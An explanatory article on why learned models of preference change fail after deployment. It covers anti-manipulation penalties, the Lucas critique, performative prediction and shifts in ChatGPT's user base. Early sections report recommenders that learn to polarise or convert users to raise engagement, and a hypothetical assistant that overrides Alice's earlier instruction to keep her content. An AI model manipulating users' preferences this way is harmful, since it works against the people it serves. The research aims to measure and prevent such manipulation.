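# How deployment makes learned models of user preference change go out of date

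## What is a learned model of preference change, and what is it used for?

A learned model of preference change is a statistical model that predicts how people's likes and wants would shift if they used a particular recommender system or AI assistant. Developers fit it to records of what the system showed or said and what people did next. Before launching a new version of the system, they can use the model to estimate whether that version would change users' preferences in ways the users did not choose, and they can train the new version to avoid doing so. But the records come from before the launch, and the launch itself changes who uses the system and how they respond to it.

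*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. Suppose we add that the assistant offers her a few dinners every evening and she picks one. The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it selects the dinners, given everything that has happened so far. Alice's *preference state* is what she favours on a given evening. Nobody can see this directly, and inferring it from what she orders requires a *choice model*, which is an assumed link between what she favours and what she does. For instance, the model might assume that she usually but not always orders the dinner she likes best. Her *preference dynamics* are the law by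 which tonight's preference state turns into tomorrow's, partly because of what the assistant offered tonight. A *dynamics model* is an estimate of that law, learned from data.

### Why a system can gain by changing its users

In the same story, the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports her eating fast food. Alice ends up content, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

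A recommender can learn to change its users without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score in two ways. It can predict better, or it can change its users (or drive some of them away) until the rest are easier to predict. A reward for long-term engagement favors the second way, because losing clicks now can lead to a larger gain later. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one lowers the system's score by 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but it also converts him, so each later one adds 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob.

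Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that found a strategy of this kind. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave the recommender 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing on studies of polarisation on social media, they made users' views harden when the recommender showed them articles from the other side. With left-wing users, the trained recommender first tried centrist and left-wing articles to test their responses. It then recommended right-wing articles for a stretch of the session. These users seldom clicked on them, but their views hardened, which made them more likely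 to click on left-wing articles afterwards. The recommender treated every user except the centrist in a similar way. The result shows that a learner will exploit such an effect where it exists, but it gives no estimate of how strong the effect is in people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulation.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, usage-based pricing and retention goals also reward developers of AI assistants for keeping people engaged, but developers rarely measure how those people fare in the longer run. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models account only for immediate preferences and do not penalise the degradation of preferences over long periods.

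Subtracting a penalty for harm from the system's score can have no effect if the calculation leaves out preference dynamics, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) proved in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. In their model, the recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find some elsewhere. If preferences stay fixed, the list most likely to get a click is also the list most likely to keep the user from looking elsewhere, so the best policy is the same however large the penalty. The penalty changes the best policy only when the calculation includes how each choice changes the user's preferences. Chee and colleagues wrote that part by hand, as a rule that pulls a user's tastes towards whatever the user last selected. The alternative is to learn the rule from data, and Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) make the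 same distinction in their review of the field, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*.

### From click records to a forecast

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed the learned approach all the way from click records to a trained recommender. They started from the observation that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than weak ones. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much preferences are manipulated in practice.

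These models are trained on a log that records, at each step, the slate (list of items) a user saw and the item they picked. Items and preferences are both vectors (lists of numbers), and a user's engagement with an item is the dot product of the two, which is large when they point the same way.

A neural network takes in a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preference state, in the form of a probability distribution. There is nothing in the log to check this belief against, because the log contains no preferences. So Carroll and colleagues pass the belief through a choice model. For each preference state *u* that the user might be in, the choice model gives the probability of picking each item on the next slate. Weighting these probabilities by the belief and adding them up gives a prediction that the log can confirm or refute:

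P(choice | history, slate) = Σᵤ P(choice | *u*, slate) × P(*u* | history)

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices users actually made. The estimated preferences are therefore the ones that best predict users' clicks.

The choice model is the conditional logit, a standard model from economics. The probability of picking an item on the slate is proportional to the exponential of β times its engagement value, where β sets how consistently people pick what they like. If Alice values one dinner at 1 and another at 0, she orders the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. The method takes this formula as known. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is close to necessary, because learning both how preferences change and how they affect behaviour looks too hard from clicks alone. Even with the formula fixed, two different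 beliefs about preferences can predict exactly the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong formula did little harm in their tests, while a more badly wrong one did more.

A developer can use the model to forecast how a new policy would affect a user's preferences before any user is exposed to it. The forecast starts from a user's real history. At each step, the network estimates the user's current preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. The program then adds the slate and the choice to the history as though they had happened, and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of the user's preferences at any later step. After the first step, the network's input includes simulated choices, so an early error can affect all later predictions.

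A second version of the procedure estimates how a user's preferences would have changed if another policy had been in place from the beginning. One network infers the user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another predicts how they would change under the other policy.

All the users in the experiments were simulated, because Carroll and colleagues needed to compare the network's estimates with true preferences, and real people's true preferences aren't on record. *HorizonBench* (2026) notes the same problem for assistants. Real chat logs don't show what a user actually prefers, so nobody can tell from them when or why a preference changed. In the simulation, every item and every preference is a direction on a circle. Users start near 130°, and at each step they drift towards preferences they expect to be more rewarding, given the kind of slate they have come to expect. β has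 a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° therefore choose what suits them very consistently, which makes them the most valuable to the recommender. This gives a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to move people there.

The data consisted of 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each. In half of them, the recommender picked at random among slates that each centred on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all kinds of content 80% of the time and one of those narrower slates the rest of the time. Carroll and colleagues trained on 7,500 of the trajectories and kept 2,500 for validation.

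### From a forecast to a penalty

Forecasting how people's preferences will change does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define a bad change by picking a *reference trajectory*, a course of preferences they are prepared to treat as acceptable, and penalising a policy for moving people's preferences away from it. A training objective with such a penalty is an *anti-manipulation objective*.

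The paper uses two references. The first holds the user at their initial preferences. The paper itself calls this very crude, since people's preferences routinely change without interference. The second is what it calls natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the shifts of someone who could see all available content and had full control over their own development. No data on such a person exist, so the paper instead uses how the same user's preferences would have changed under a recommender that shows a random selection, which is a disputable substitute.

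To measure distance, they take the items the user picked under the new policy and ask how much the user would have enjoyed them with the reference preferences instead. Write *x*ₜ for the item picked at step *t*, *u*ₜ for the user's preference state at that step, and *r*ₜ for the reference. With E standing for the average over possible outcomes, the distance is

D(*r*) = Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*r*ₜ ]

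Let *u*₀ be the initial preferences and *n*ₜ the natural ones. The penalised objective is total engagement minus the two distances, weighted by *a* and *b*:

Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ ] − *a* D(*u*₀) − *b* D(*n*)

Collecting terms and rescaling (for *a* + *b* below 1) turns this into a plain sum,

Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + *a*′ *x*ₜ·*u*₀ + *b*′ *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ ]

where *a*′ is *a*/(1 − *a* − *b*) and *b*′ is *b*/(1 − *a* − *b*). In the experiments all three terms have equal weight. So the policy earns credit for pleasing the user as they now are, the user as they were at the start, and the user as they would have become under random recommendations.

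On the circle, the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, suppose a user started at 130° and would naturally have drifted to 80°. If the recommender has moved this user to 270° and serves an item there, engagement is 1, the maximum, but the item scores −0.77 under the initial preferences and −0.98 under the natural ones, for a total of about −0.75. If it leaves the user at 130° and serves an item there, the three scores are 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders on the simulated users' true dynamics, the penalty cut cumulative engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. With the learned model instead of the true dynamics, the scores changed, but the penalised policy still ranked first.

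Outside a simulation, every part of that sum would come from the learned model. The model stands in for users during training and estimates their current preferences. It also supplies both references, because nobody observes a user's initial preferences or the path that user would have taken under random recommendations.

For assistants, researchers have built some of these pieces separately. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a cap on how far an assistant may move a person's expected preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them, with one limit on the total and another on each step. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching assistant, a human tutor. They write that how preferences evolve "must be learned rather than assumed", and they leave that learning to future research. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training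 User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built a simulated user that developers can already use to train assistants. It generates a hidden state and then the user's next message, much as Carroll and colleagues' network goes from belief to choice. However, the hidden state is a verdict on the assistant's last answer, with a rating from 1 to 5, and it covers one conversation rather than months of use. The simulator learned from about 130,000 ChatGPT conversations, taken from a collection published in 2024, so it imitates people talking to a much older assistant than the ones it would now help train.

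### What the method takes for granted

A forecast of this kind depends on how varied the past policies were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general requirement for learning from logs, which is that past policies must have given some probability to everything the new policy might try, because reweighting can't recover an outcome that nobody observed. Carroll and colleagues say only that one can be hopeful if the data come from many diverse policies. Their own data met the requirement for single slates, because the logging policies gave some probability to every slate that the trained recommenders could choose. But the data covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of slates. Six slates over ten steps allow about 60 million sequences, and there were 7,500 trajectories, so the network has to generalise. It did so well in one direct test, where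 its forecast for 1,000 users under the random recommender closely resembled what happened. That test was easy, though, because about four in ten of the slates in the data were exactly the mix that the random recommender shows.

The people in the log also have to resemble the people who will use the new system. Each simulated run in effect draws a user from the old population and follows that user forward, so if the new system attracts different users, the average over runs describes the wrong population. This problem could not arise in the experiments, because the validation users came from the same distribution as the training users.

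Finally, future users' preferences have to change by the same rule as past users' preferences did. The network can represent a user whose tastes move a long way in ten steps, but once training ends, the same history always produces the same prediction, and the choice model is fixed too. Carroll and colleagues simulated users who followed a single rule in every trajectory. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways that depend partly on their beliefs about the world, and they warn that capturing this might take much more, and more diverse, data.

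## How can a model that already predicts change go out of date?

An ordinary click predictor goes out of date when people's tastes change. Developers build a dynamics model to forecast those changes, so a change in taste doesn't by itself make the model wrong. If it forecast that Alice would drift from salads to burgers over the spring, and she did, it was right. But it can go out of date if tastes start to change in a different way, just as a tide table can if someone dredges the harbour and the water begins to rise and fall differently.

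*HorizonBench* tests assistants for a simpler fault, which is relying on a user's old preferences after they have changed. It contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of chat history. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that keeps answering her in the Socratic style is relying on her old preferences, and all 25 frontier models tested made mistakes of this kind. But the rule by which a promotion changes people's preferences may have stayed the same, in which case a model of that rule would still be accurate. A dynamics model goes out of date if the rule changes, or if the people it describes are replaced by people who follow a different rule.

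### Four things that can change

Suppose developers want to know how far users' preferences move in an average week under a policy π. They can sort the users into groups, numbered *i*, and add up:

A(π) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σᵤ *p*ᵢ(*u*) *F*ᵢ(*u*, π)

Here *w*ᵢ is a group's share of all users, and *p*ᵢ(*u*) is the share of that group whose preference state is currently *u*. *F*ᵢ(*u*, π) is how far people in that group and state move in a week on average.

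The model takes people's current preference state, *p*, as an input, so it follows their preferences step by step as they drift. If people who already love a certain kind of reply have little further to go, the model correctly predicts slower change as more people reach that point. The model goes out of date when *F*, the law that determines how preferences change, itself changes, because its predictions are then wrong even for people in the same state as before. A change in the mix of users, *w*, also makes the average prediction wrong, even if each person responds as before.

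The log contains only choices, so developers need the choice model to work out *p* and *F* from it. The choice model doesn't appear in the formula itself, which is about preferences. Suppose Alice, who values her two dinners at 1 and 0, chooses more carefully after some months with the app. Her β rises from 1 to 4, and she orders the better dinner 98% of the time instead of 73%. Her preferences are the same, but a model with β still set to 1 can fit the 98% only with a gap of 4 between the two dinners, so its estimate of how strongly she prefers the better one would quadruple.

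Machine learning researchers usually use a coarser division between *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but their relation to outcomes does not, and *concept shift*, where that relation changes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate both with hospitals. A system that predicts which patients are urgent may change who comes in and when, although the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. A system that predicts readmissions may prompt follow-up care that prevents them, so the same symptoms no longer lead to the same outcome. Krueger and colleagues apply the division to recommenders, where covariate shift is a change in the user base and concept shift is a change in a given user's interests. This division is too coarse for a dynamics model, because a change in a user's interests may be exactly what the model predicted.

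In an invented example, a company launches an assistant that can reply in a warm style. The company measures how much each user likes that style on a 100-point scale. Newcomers' scores rise by 2 points a week, and experienced users' scores rise by 0.5. At launch, 80% of users are newcomers, and the other 20% have experience from a two-month trial. Weighted by these shares, the average rise is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 points a week. The company's model predicts this figure because it was fitted to users in the same proportions.

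A year later, only 40% of users are newcomers. They are late adopters, who respond more strongly and move 3 points a week, while experienced users still move 0.5. The average is now 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 points a week.

The error is only 0.2 because two larger changes partly cancel. If the model applies 1.7 to everyone, it puts the movement of newcomers more than 40% too low and that of experienced users more than three times too high. Whether the rise from 2 to 3 counts as a new law depends on its cause, which the averages don't show. If the late adopters would also have moved 3 points a week at launch, no individual's law has changed and the company has acquired different customers. If they would have moved 2 at launch, the law has changed.

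### The Lucas critique

The general argument that a change of policy can change the law comes from economics. In the 1970s, economists used statistical models to compare the effects of different government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas wrote the common form of these models as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. Like a dynamics model, this is a model of change. To compare policies, economists fed in different values of *x* and let the model run.

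Lucas objected that this works only if θ stays the same under every policy. The numbers in θ summarise the decisions of people and firms, who decide partly based on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore changes θ. So Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy. A relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another, which economists call the Lucas critique.

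Lucas gives the example of a tax credit that pays part of the cost of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits with a method that in effect treated each credit as permanent. But governments offer these credits in a slump because a temporary credit leads firms to buy equipment sooner. In Lucas's simple model, if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, and firms know this, switching it on raises the stock of equipment they want about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies. In the most extreme case the ratio is about 7. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower these figures somewhat, though the effect might still be several times the original estimate.

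A model that forecasts accurately under one policy can still fail under another. Economic forecasters did well over short periods, but Lucas pointed out that they kept adjusting their models to correct the latest errors. This lets a model track a θ that drifts slowly, but it gives no information about what θ would be under an untried policy. A dynamics model of user preferences has the same limitation. It may predict next week's choices very well under the present assistant, even for held-out users, and still be wrong about choices under the next assistant.

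It is less clear how far the argument applies to users of an assistant. Lucas had in mind people who look ahead. The simulated users of Carroll and colleagues do this to a degree, since their preferences move towards what they expect to find rewarding. But they form their expectations only from the slates they see, and the network gets the same slates as input, so it can learn the effect. Real users also hear about a new version from friends, the news or the company itself, and a log of slates and choices doesn't record that. A person's response to warm replies could also fade through repetition, even if they don't look ahead. So Lucas gives a reason to doubt that the law will still hold after a launch, and explains one way it could fail, but gives no evidence about how assistant users behave.

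Economists have also looked for cases where old estimates remain usable. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument from Leeper and Zha that if a policy change is modest enough, the public may take a long time to notice it, and until then the old relations hold. By analogy, a developer who makes an assistant slightly warmer may be able to keep using an old dynamics model for a while. Lucas had already considered a similar hope and called it "both false and misleading". Some policies change behaviour at once, such as an income tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary. When behaviour changes slowly, a developer who looks only at the first few weeks misses the effects that come later.

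McKay and Wolf (2023) give a different condition, which is that policy affects people only through the path they expect it to take. If that holds, data on past surprises can be enough to work out what a new rule would do. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls this "a scope condition rather than a resolution" of the critique, meaning that it limits where the method applies. The equivalent for an assistant would be that users respond only to the replies they expect to get. This would fail if, for instance, users trusted the same warm reply less once they knew that the company had trained the assistant to keep them subscribed.

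### When the model changes its own data

Lucas's objection concerns what happens when a government changes policy. Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. In *Performative Prediction*, they give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

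The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would invalidate itself because people would act on it. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If the forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast must then meet the diagonal somewhere, where the two are equal.

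Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning with a *distribution map*, in which *D*(*m*) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model *m*. For an example similar to their coin toss, suppose that people click on a certain video 70% of the time, and that a site gives the video a better place on the page if it predicts a high click rate. Suppose the better place raises the click rate by a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model fitted before launch predicts 70%. Using that prediction raises the click rate to 74%, so the model is now out of date. A prediction of 75% would have been correct, because using it would have raised the click rate to 75%. A model that predicts 75% is therefore a *stable point*, meaning that refitting would leave it unchanged. Much of the theory is about when repeated refitting leads to a stable point.

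A dynamics model influences users less directly, because they never see its predictions. Developers use the model to train a policy, the policy shapes what users see, and the users' choices become the data for the next model. Both the mix of users and their responses can change along the way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the distribution map covers changes in who or what the inputs are as well as changes in the outcomes that follow from them.

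The basic map leaves out time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model on two different dates produces the same data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to a model "as if it were the first model deployed". In the invented example, the company runs the same assistant all year, but the average falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The basic map can't represent this fall because its output depends only on the deployed model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the current state of the population as well, which allows some groups to adapt faster than others.

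*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyzes a special case of the version with memory. Each group of users has a fixed data distribution, and the group's size changes according to how accurate the model is for it, so only the weights *w* change in the formula for A(π). This could explain the falling share of newcomers in the example, but not a change in how the same person would respond.

### Induced drift and outside drift

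Drift that deployment causes is *induced drift*, and drift that would have happened without the system is *outside drift*. Lucas added that some of the drift in θ had nothing to do with policy, and gave technological change as an example. Krueger and colleagues describe another case of outside drift, in which a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads.

In practice the two usually come together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them into one formula, here with the model written as *m*:

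*D*ₜ(*m*) = (1 − αₜ) *D*(*m*) + αₜ *P*ₜ

*D*(*m*) is the population's response to the model, *P*ₜ is a distribution that changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets their proportions at time *t*. All drift is induced by the model when αₜ is 0 and comes from outside when αₜ is 1. The formula adds the two parts, so it suits cases where they change independently. It fits less well when they interact, for example if a rival product makes people tired of warm replies, which changes how they respond to this assistant's.

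What changes and what causes the change are separate questions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of systems that go on learning in a changing world, calls them the "scope" and the "driver" of the change. Any of the four things that can change may do so for either reason, as these invented cases show:

| What changes | Induced drift | Outside drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference state | Warm replies lead a user to like warmth more | A bereavement leads a user to want warmer replies |
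| Law of change | After months of warm replies, each further one moves a user less | After a public scandal about flattering AI, warm replies move people less |
| Choice model | Users find out that a thumbs-up brings more of the same, and press it in order to steer | A phone update makes people press the button by accident more often |
| Mix of users | People who dislike warm replies cancel | A new school year brings in students |

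A learner that confuses change it causes with change from outside can choose the wrong actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that does one task a day and earns a reward of 10 if it runs or 8 if it walks. Running wears out the motors, so both running and walking earn less the next day. On any given day running still earns more than walking, so a learner that attributes the decline to outside causes will run every day and speed up the damage, even though walking earns more over time.

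The robot's past data are misleading too. If it has mostly been running, its records also show the earnings from walking falling, and someone might conclude that they would fall even if it walked instead. Similarly, records from an assistant that mostly gave warm replies may show people responding less and less to plain ones. But that decline occurred under a warm assistant, and people's responses might change differently under a plain one.

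### Is a new law only a missing variable?

Perhaps no law ever changes, and what looks like a new law is an old one that depends on a variable the developers left out. In the example, if the model's description of a user includes *tenure*, how long the person has used the assistant, a single fixed law gives 2 points a week for newcomers and 0.5 for experienced users. The fall in the share of newcomers then causes no error.

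In principle, a model that predicts change need not go out of date. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a law that changes with time can be rewritten as a fixed law by including time in the state. Carroll and colleagues set up their problem this way. They assume that behind each user's preferences is a fuller internal state that follows a fixed law. By definition, this state includes everything that affects the user's long-term behaviour, though their method never represents it explicitly.

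But adding a variable to the state helps only if the data cover the values that will matter. If the date is added, the law no longer changes next year, but there are still no data from next year, so the forecast is no better. Tenure is more promising because different people reach the same tenure at different times. Before launch, though, nobody has used the new assistant for longer than the company's two-month trial. Its records can show how people's responses change between the first week and the eighth, but they contain nothing about the fiftieth. The figure of 0.5 came from people in roughly their second month. The example stipulates that it still holds a year later, but the company would have had to guess. The records of Carroll and colleagues' simulated users have the same limitation, since each stops after ten steps.

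The company may have customers who used its previous assistant for years, but their long tenure came under a different policy. To use their data, the company must assume that tenure has the same effect under both assistants, which is the kind of assumption Lucas criticized. The model also omits the difference between early and late adopters. Adding tenure alone would change its forecast for the end of the year from 1.7 points a week to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, which is further from the true 1.5.

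Other missing variables have the same value for everyone at any given time, such as how familiar the public is with AI assistants. Data from a million users contains only one record of how society got used to the technology, even though it contains a million records of individual tenure. Chandak and colleagues make this point about medicine, where a population's health has a single long history and nobody can observe another.

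Past data are useful only if some part of the process stays fixed. Chandak and colleagues note that if change is arbitrary, it may be impossible to say anything informative about a policy's future performance, even when all the change comes from outside. They therefore assume "higher-order stationarity", which means that conditions change but the way they change does not. A dynamics model already makes this kind of assumption, since it lets preferences change but holds the law governing that change fixed. Developers could instead study how the law changed over several past launches, but they would then be assuming that the next launch will resemble those.

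After launch, the missing data on tenure begin to arrive, but the first data on people with a year's tenure take a year to collect. Those people signed up at the start and stayed, and they may respond differently from those who joined later or left.

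## How does the user population change after launch?

A year after launch, an assistant's users differ from the people its dynamics model describes, because new people have joined and some of the early ones have left. These arrivals and departures change the group shares *w*ᵢ in the formula for A(π). The resulting errors are hardest to detect under *selective retention*, where people stay or leave depending on how they respond to the system.

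### Who joins later

Early adopters seek out a new product, while later users may come because it has become cheaper, works in their language or does something new. The best public record of such a change in users is for ChatGPT. In September 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations on its consumer plans, using first names as a rough guide to gender. In the first few months after launch, around 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names, according to a passage quoted in an economist's commentary, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, so the masculine share had fallen to 48%.

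The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues sorted users into *cohorts*, groups who signed up in the same period. Later cohorts sent a slightly larger share of non-work messages, but more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within cohorts rather than through the arrival of new ones. If that proportion holds for the 20-point rise, changes within cohorts account for at least 13 points of it.

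A cohort's mix of messages can change without any person's mix changing, though. If people who used ChatGPT mainly for work left, the rest of their cohort would send a larger share of non-work messages without anyone changing their habits. The share also rises if people who send mostly non-work messages write more. Suppose two people each send ten messages a day, one always about work and the other never. If the second starts sending thirty, the non-work share goes from 50% to 75%.

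OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. A log of messages therefore gives extra weight to people who have become heavy users, while *w*ᵢ counts each person once.

OpenAI has since published a longer series, which samples a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all the files. They give shares of messages, not of users:

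| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The changes in age and gender can't explain most of the changes in use. Chatterji and colleagues report that work makes up a larger share of older users' messages than of younger users', so an ageing user base should have raised the share of work, but it fell by more than a third. Users with feminine names are more likely to ask for help with writing, yet writing fell as their share rose. Users with masculine names ask for more technical help, and their share of messages dropped by about a sixth. Even if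 they had sent every technical request in July 2024, that drop alone would have reduced technical help only from 13.5% to about 11%.

Some of the rest may come from what OpenAI counts. The series excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it loses programmers who move from ChatGPT to Codex, as well as anyone who switches to a company account. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier study. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated earlier months. In the new series, the share of non-work messages is 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the second figure with the earlier study's 73% for June 2025 would wrongly suggest that people had gone back to using ChatGPT for work.

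People over 35 also sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country, and in France and Czechia the share rose by more than ten percentage points, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. A company's own decisions can cause such changes. About three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's free plan are unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a low-cost paid plan. A company that expands its free plan is therefore likely to end up with a different mix of uses as well as more users.

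A dynamics model fitted to ChatGPT's first users would therefore describe a much more male population than the later one, and a model fitted in mid-2024 would describe a younger one. It is less clear how much this would matter, because these figures show who writes to ChatGPT and what they ask for, but not whether, say, a 60-year-old's preferences shift faster or slower than a student's under the same replies. If they shift at the same rate, the changes in the table don't harm the forecast. Otherwise, the model needs separate estimates for each group, and the early log may contain too few older users to estimate theirs.

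### Why a shrinking group can keep shrinking

Departures change the mix of users when some groups leave at higher rates than others. People tend to leave a system that serves them badly, and developers then refit the system on those who stayed. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of speech recognition that works worse for non-native speakers. If these speakers stop using it, the next version learns from fewer of them and serves them even worse.

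Their model tracks the number of users in group *k* from one period to the next:

*N*ₖ(*t*+1) = *N*ₖ(*t*) × πₖ(*t*) + βₖ

Here βₖ is the number of newcomers per period, and πₖ(*t*) is the retention rate, the probability that a current user stays (unrelated to the policy π). If the retention rate stays fixed, the group settles at βₖ/(1 − πₖ) users. A modest difference in retention can therefore make one group much larger than another that joins at the same rate. For example, if 100 people from each of two groups join every month, and the service keeps 90% of one group and 80% of the other from month to month, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users.

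Now suppose the company refits the service to minimise its average error over these 1,500 people. The larger group has twice the weight in that average, so the new version suits it better and the smaller group worse. If retention changes to 92% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller, the groups will approach 1,250 and 333 users. The smaller group's share will then fall from 33% to 21%, so the next refit will favour the larger group even more.

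Zhang, Tekin and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. The main condition is that whenever a group's share grows, refitting raises that group's retention and lowers the other's. This holds, for instance, when the developer minimises average error, people leave more often as their own group's error rises, and every change in the mix changes each group's error. The proof also requires particular starting numbers of users, but a service that starts almost empty, like a newly launched one, always meets this requirement. They also found that the decline can speed up if the system's decisions change the people in each group.

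They warn that a disadvantaged group may eventually vanish. In their equation, however, the group always has at least its latest newcomers, so its share can approach zero only if the other group keeps growing and loses almost nobody. Their main condition, that a larger majority makes the assistant worse for the minority, may also not hold if the assistant works out from the conversation what kind of user it has and adapts, because it may then serve both groups well.

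People who leave one service often go to another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several services that each retrain on their own users, while each group of users moves towards whichever service makes fewer errors for it. In the paper's main example, a group's share of use at each service is multiplied every round by exp(−γ × error), where γ sets how fast people move, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. If a group starts evenly split between two services with errors of 0.2 and 0.5, and γ is 1, the better service has 57% of the group's use after one round and 95% after ten, even if neither service changes. Retraining speeds this up, because the better service receives more of the group's data and improves for that group while the other gets worse.

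For a broad class of such rules, Dean and colleagues proved that in every outcome that recovers from small disturbances, each group uses only one service. They find that users get better predictions this way than from a single service that neglects its minority. But each service then has data only on its own segment. A dynamics model fitted to that data could pass every test on the service's current users and still fail when people from another segment join because the service releases a new version or a rival closes.

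The groups in this theory can also be kinds of task. Dean and colleagues suggest that if one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may come to receive mostly the prompts it already handles well. A student might then use both models, and each company would see only part of what the student wants. If the student moved a task from one model to the other, the first company might mistake the move for a loss of interest in that task.

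In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They compared people who spent at least 70% of their interactions on popular items with people who spent at least 70% on niche ones, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche group left, compared with a quarter of the popular-item group. If the two groups had started equal in size, the niche group would have fallen from 50% of their combined users to about 40% of those who remained.

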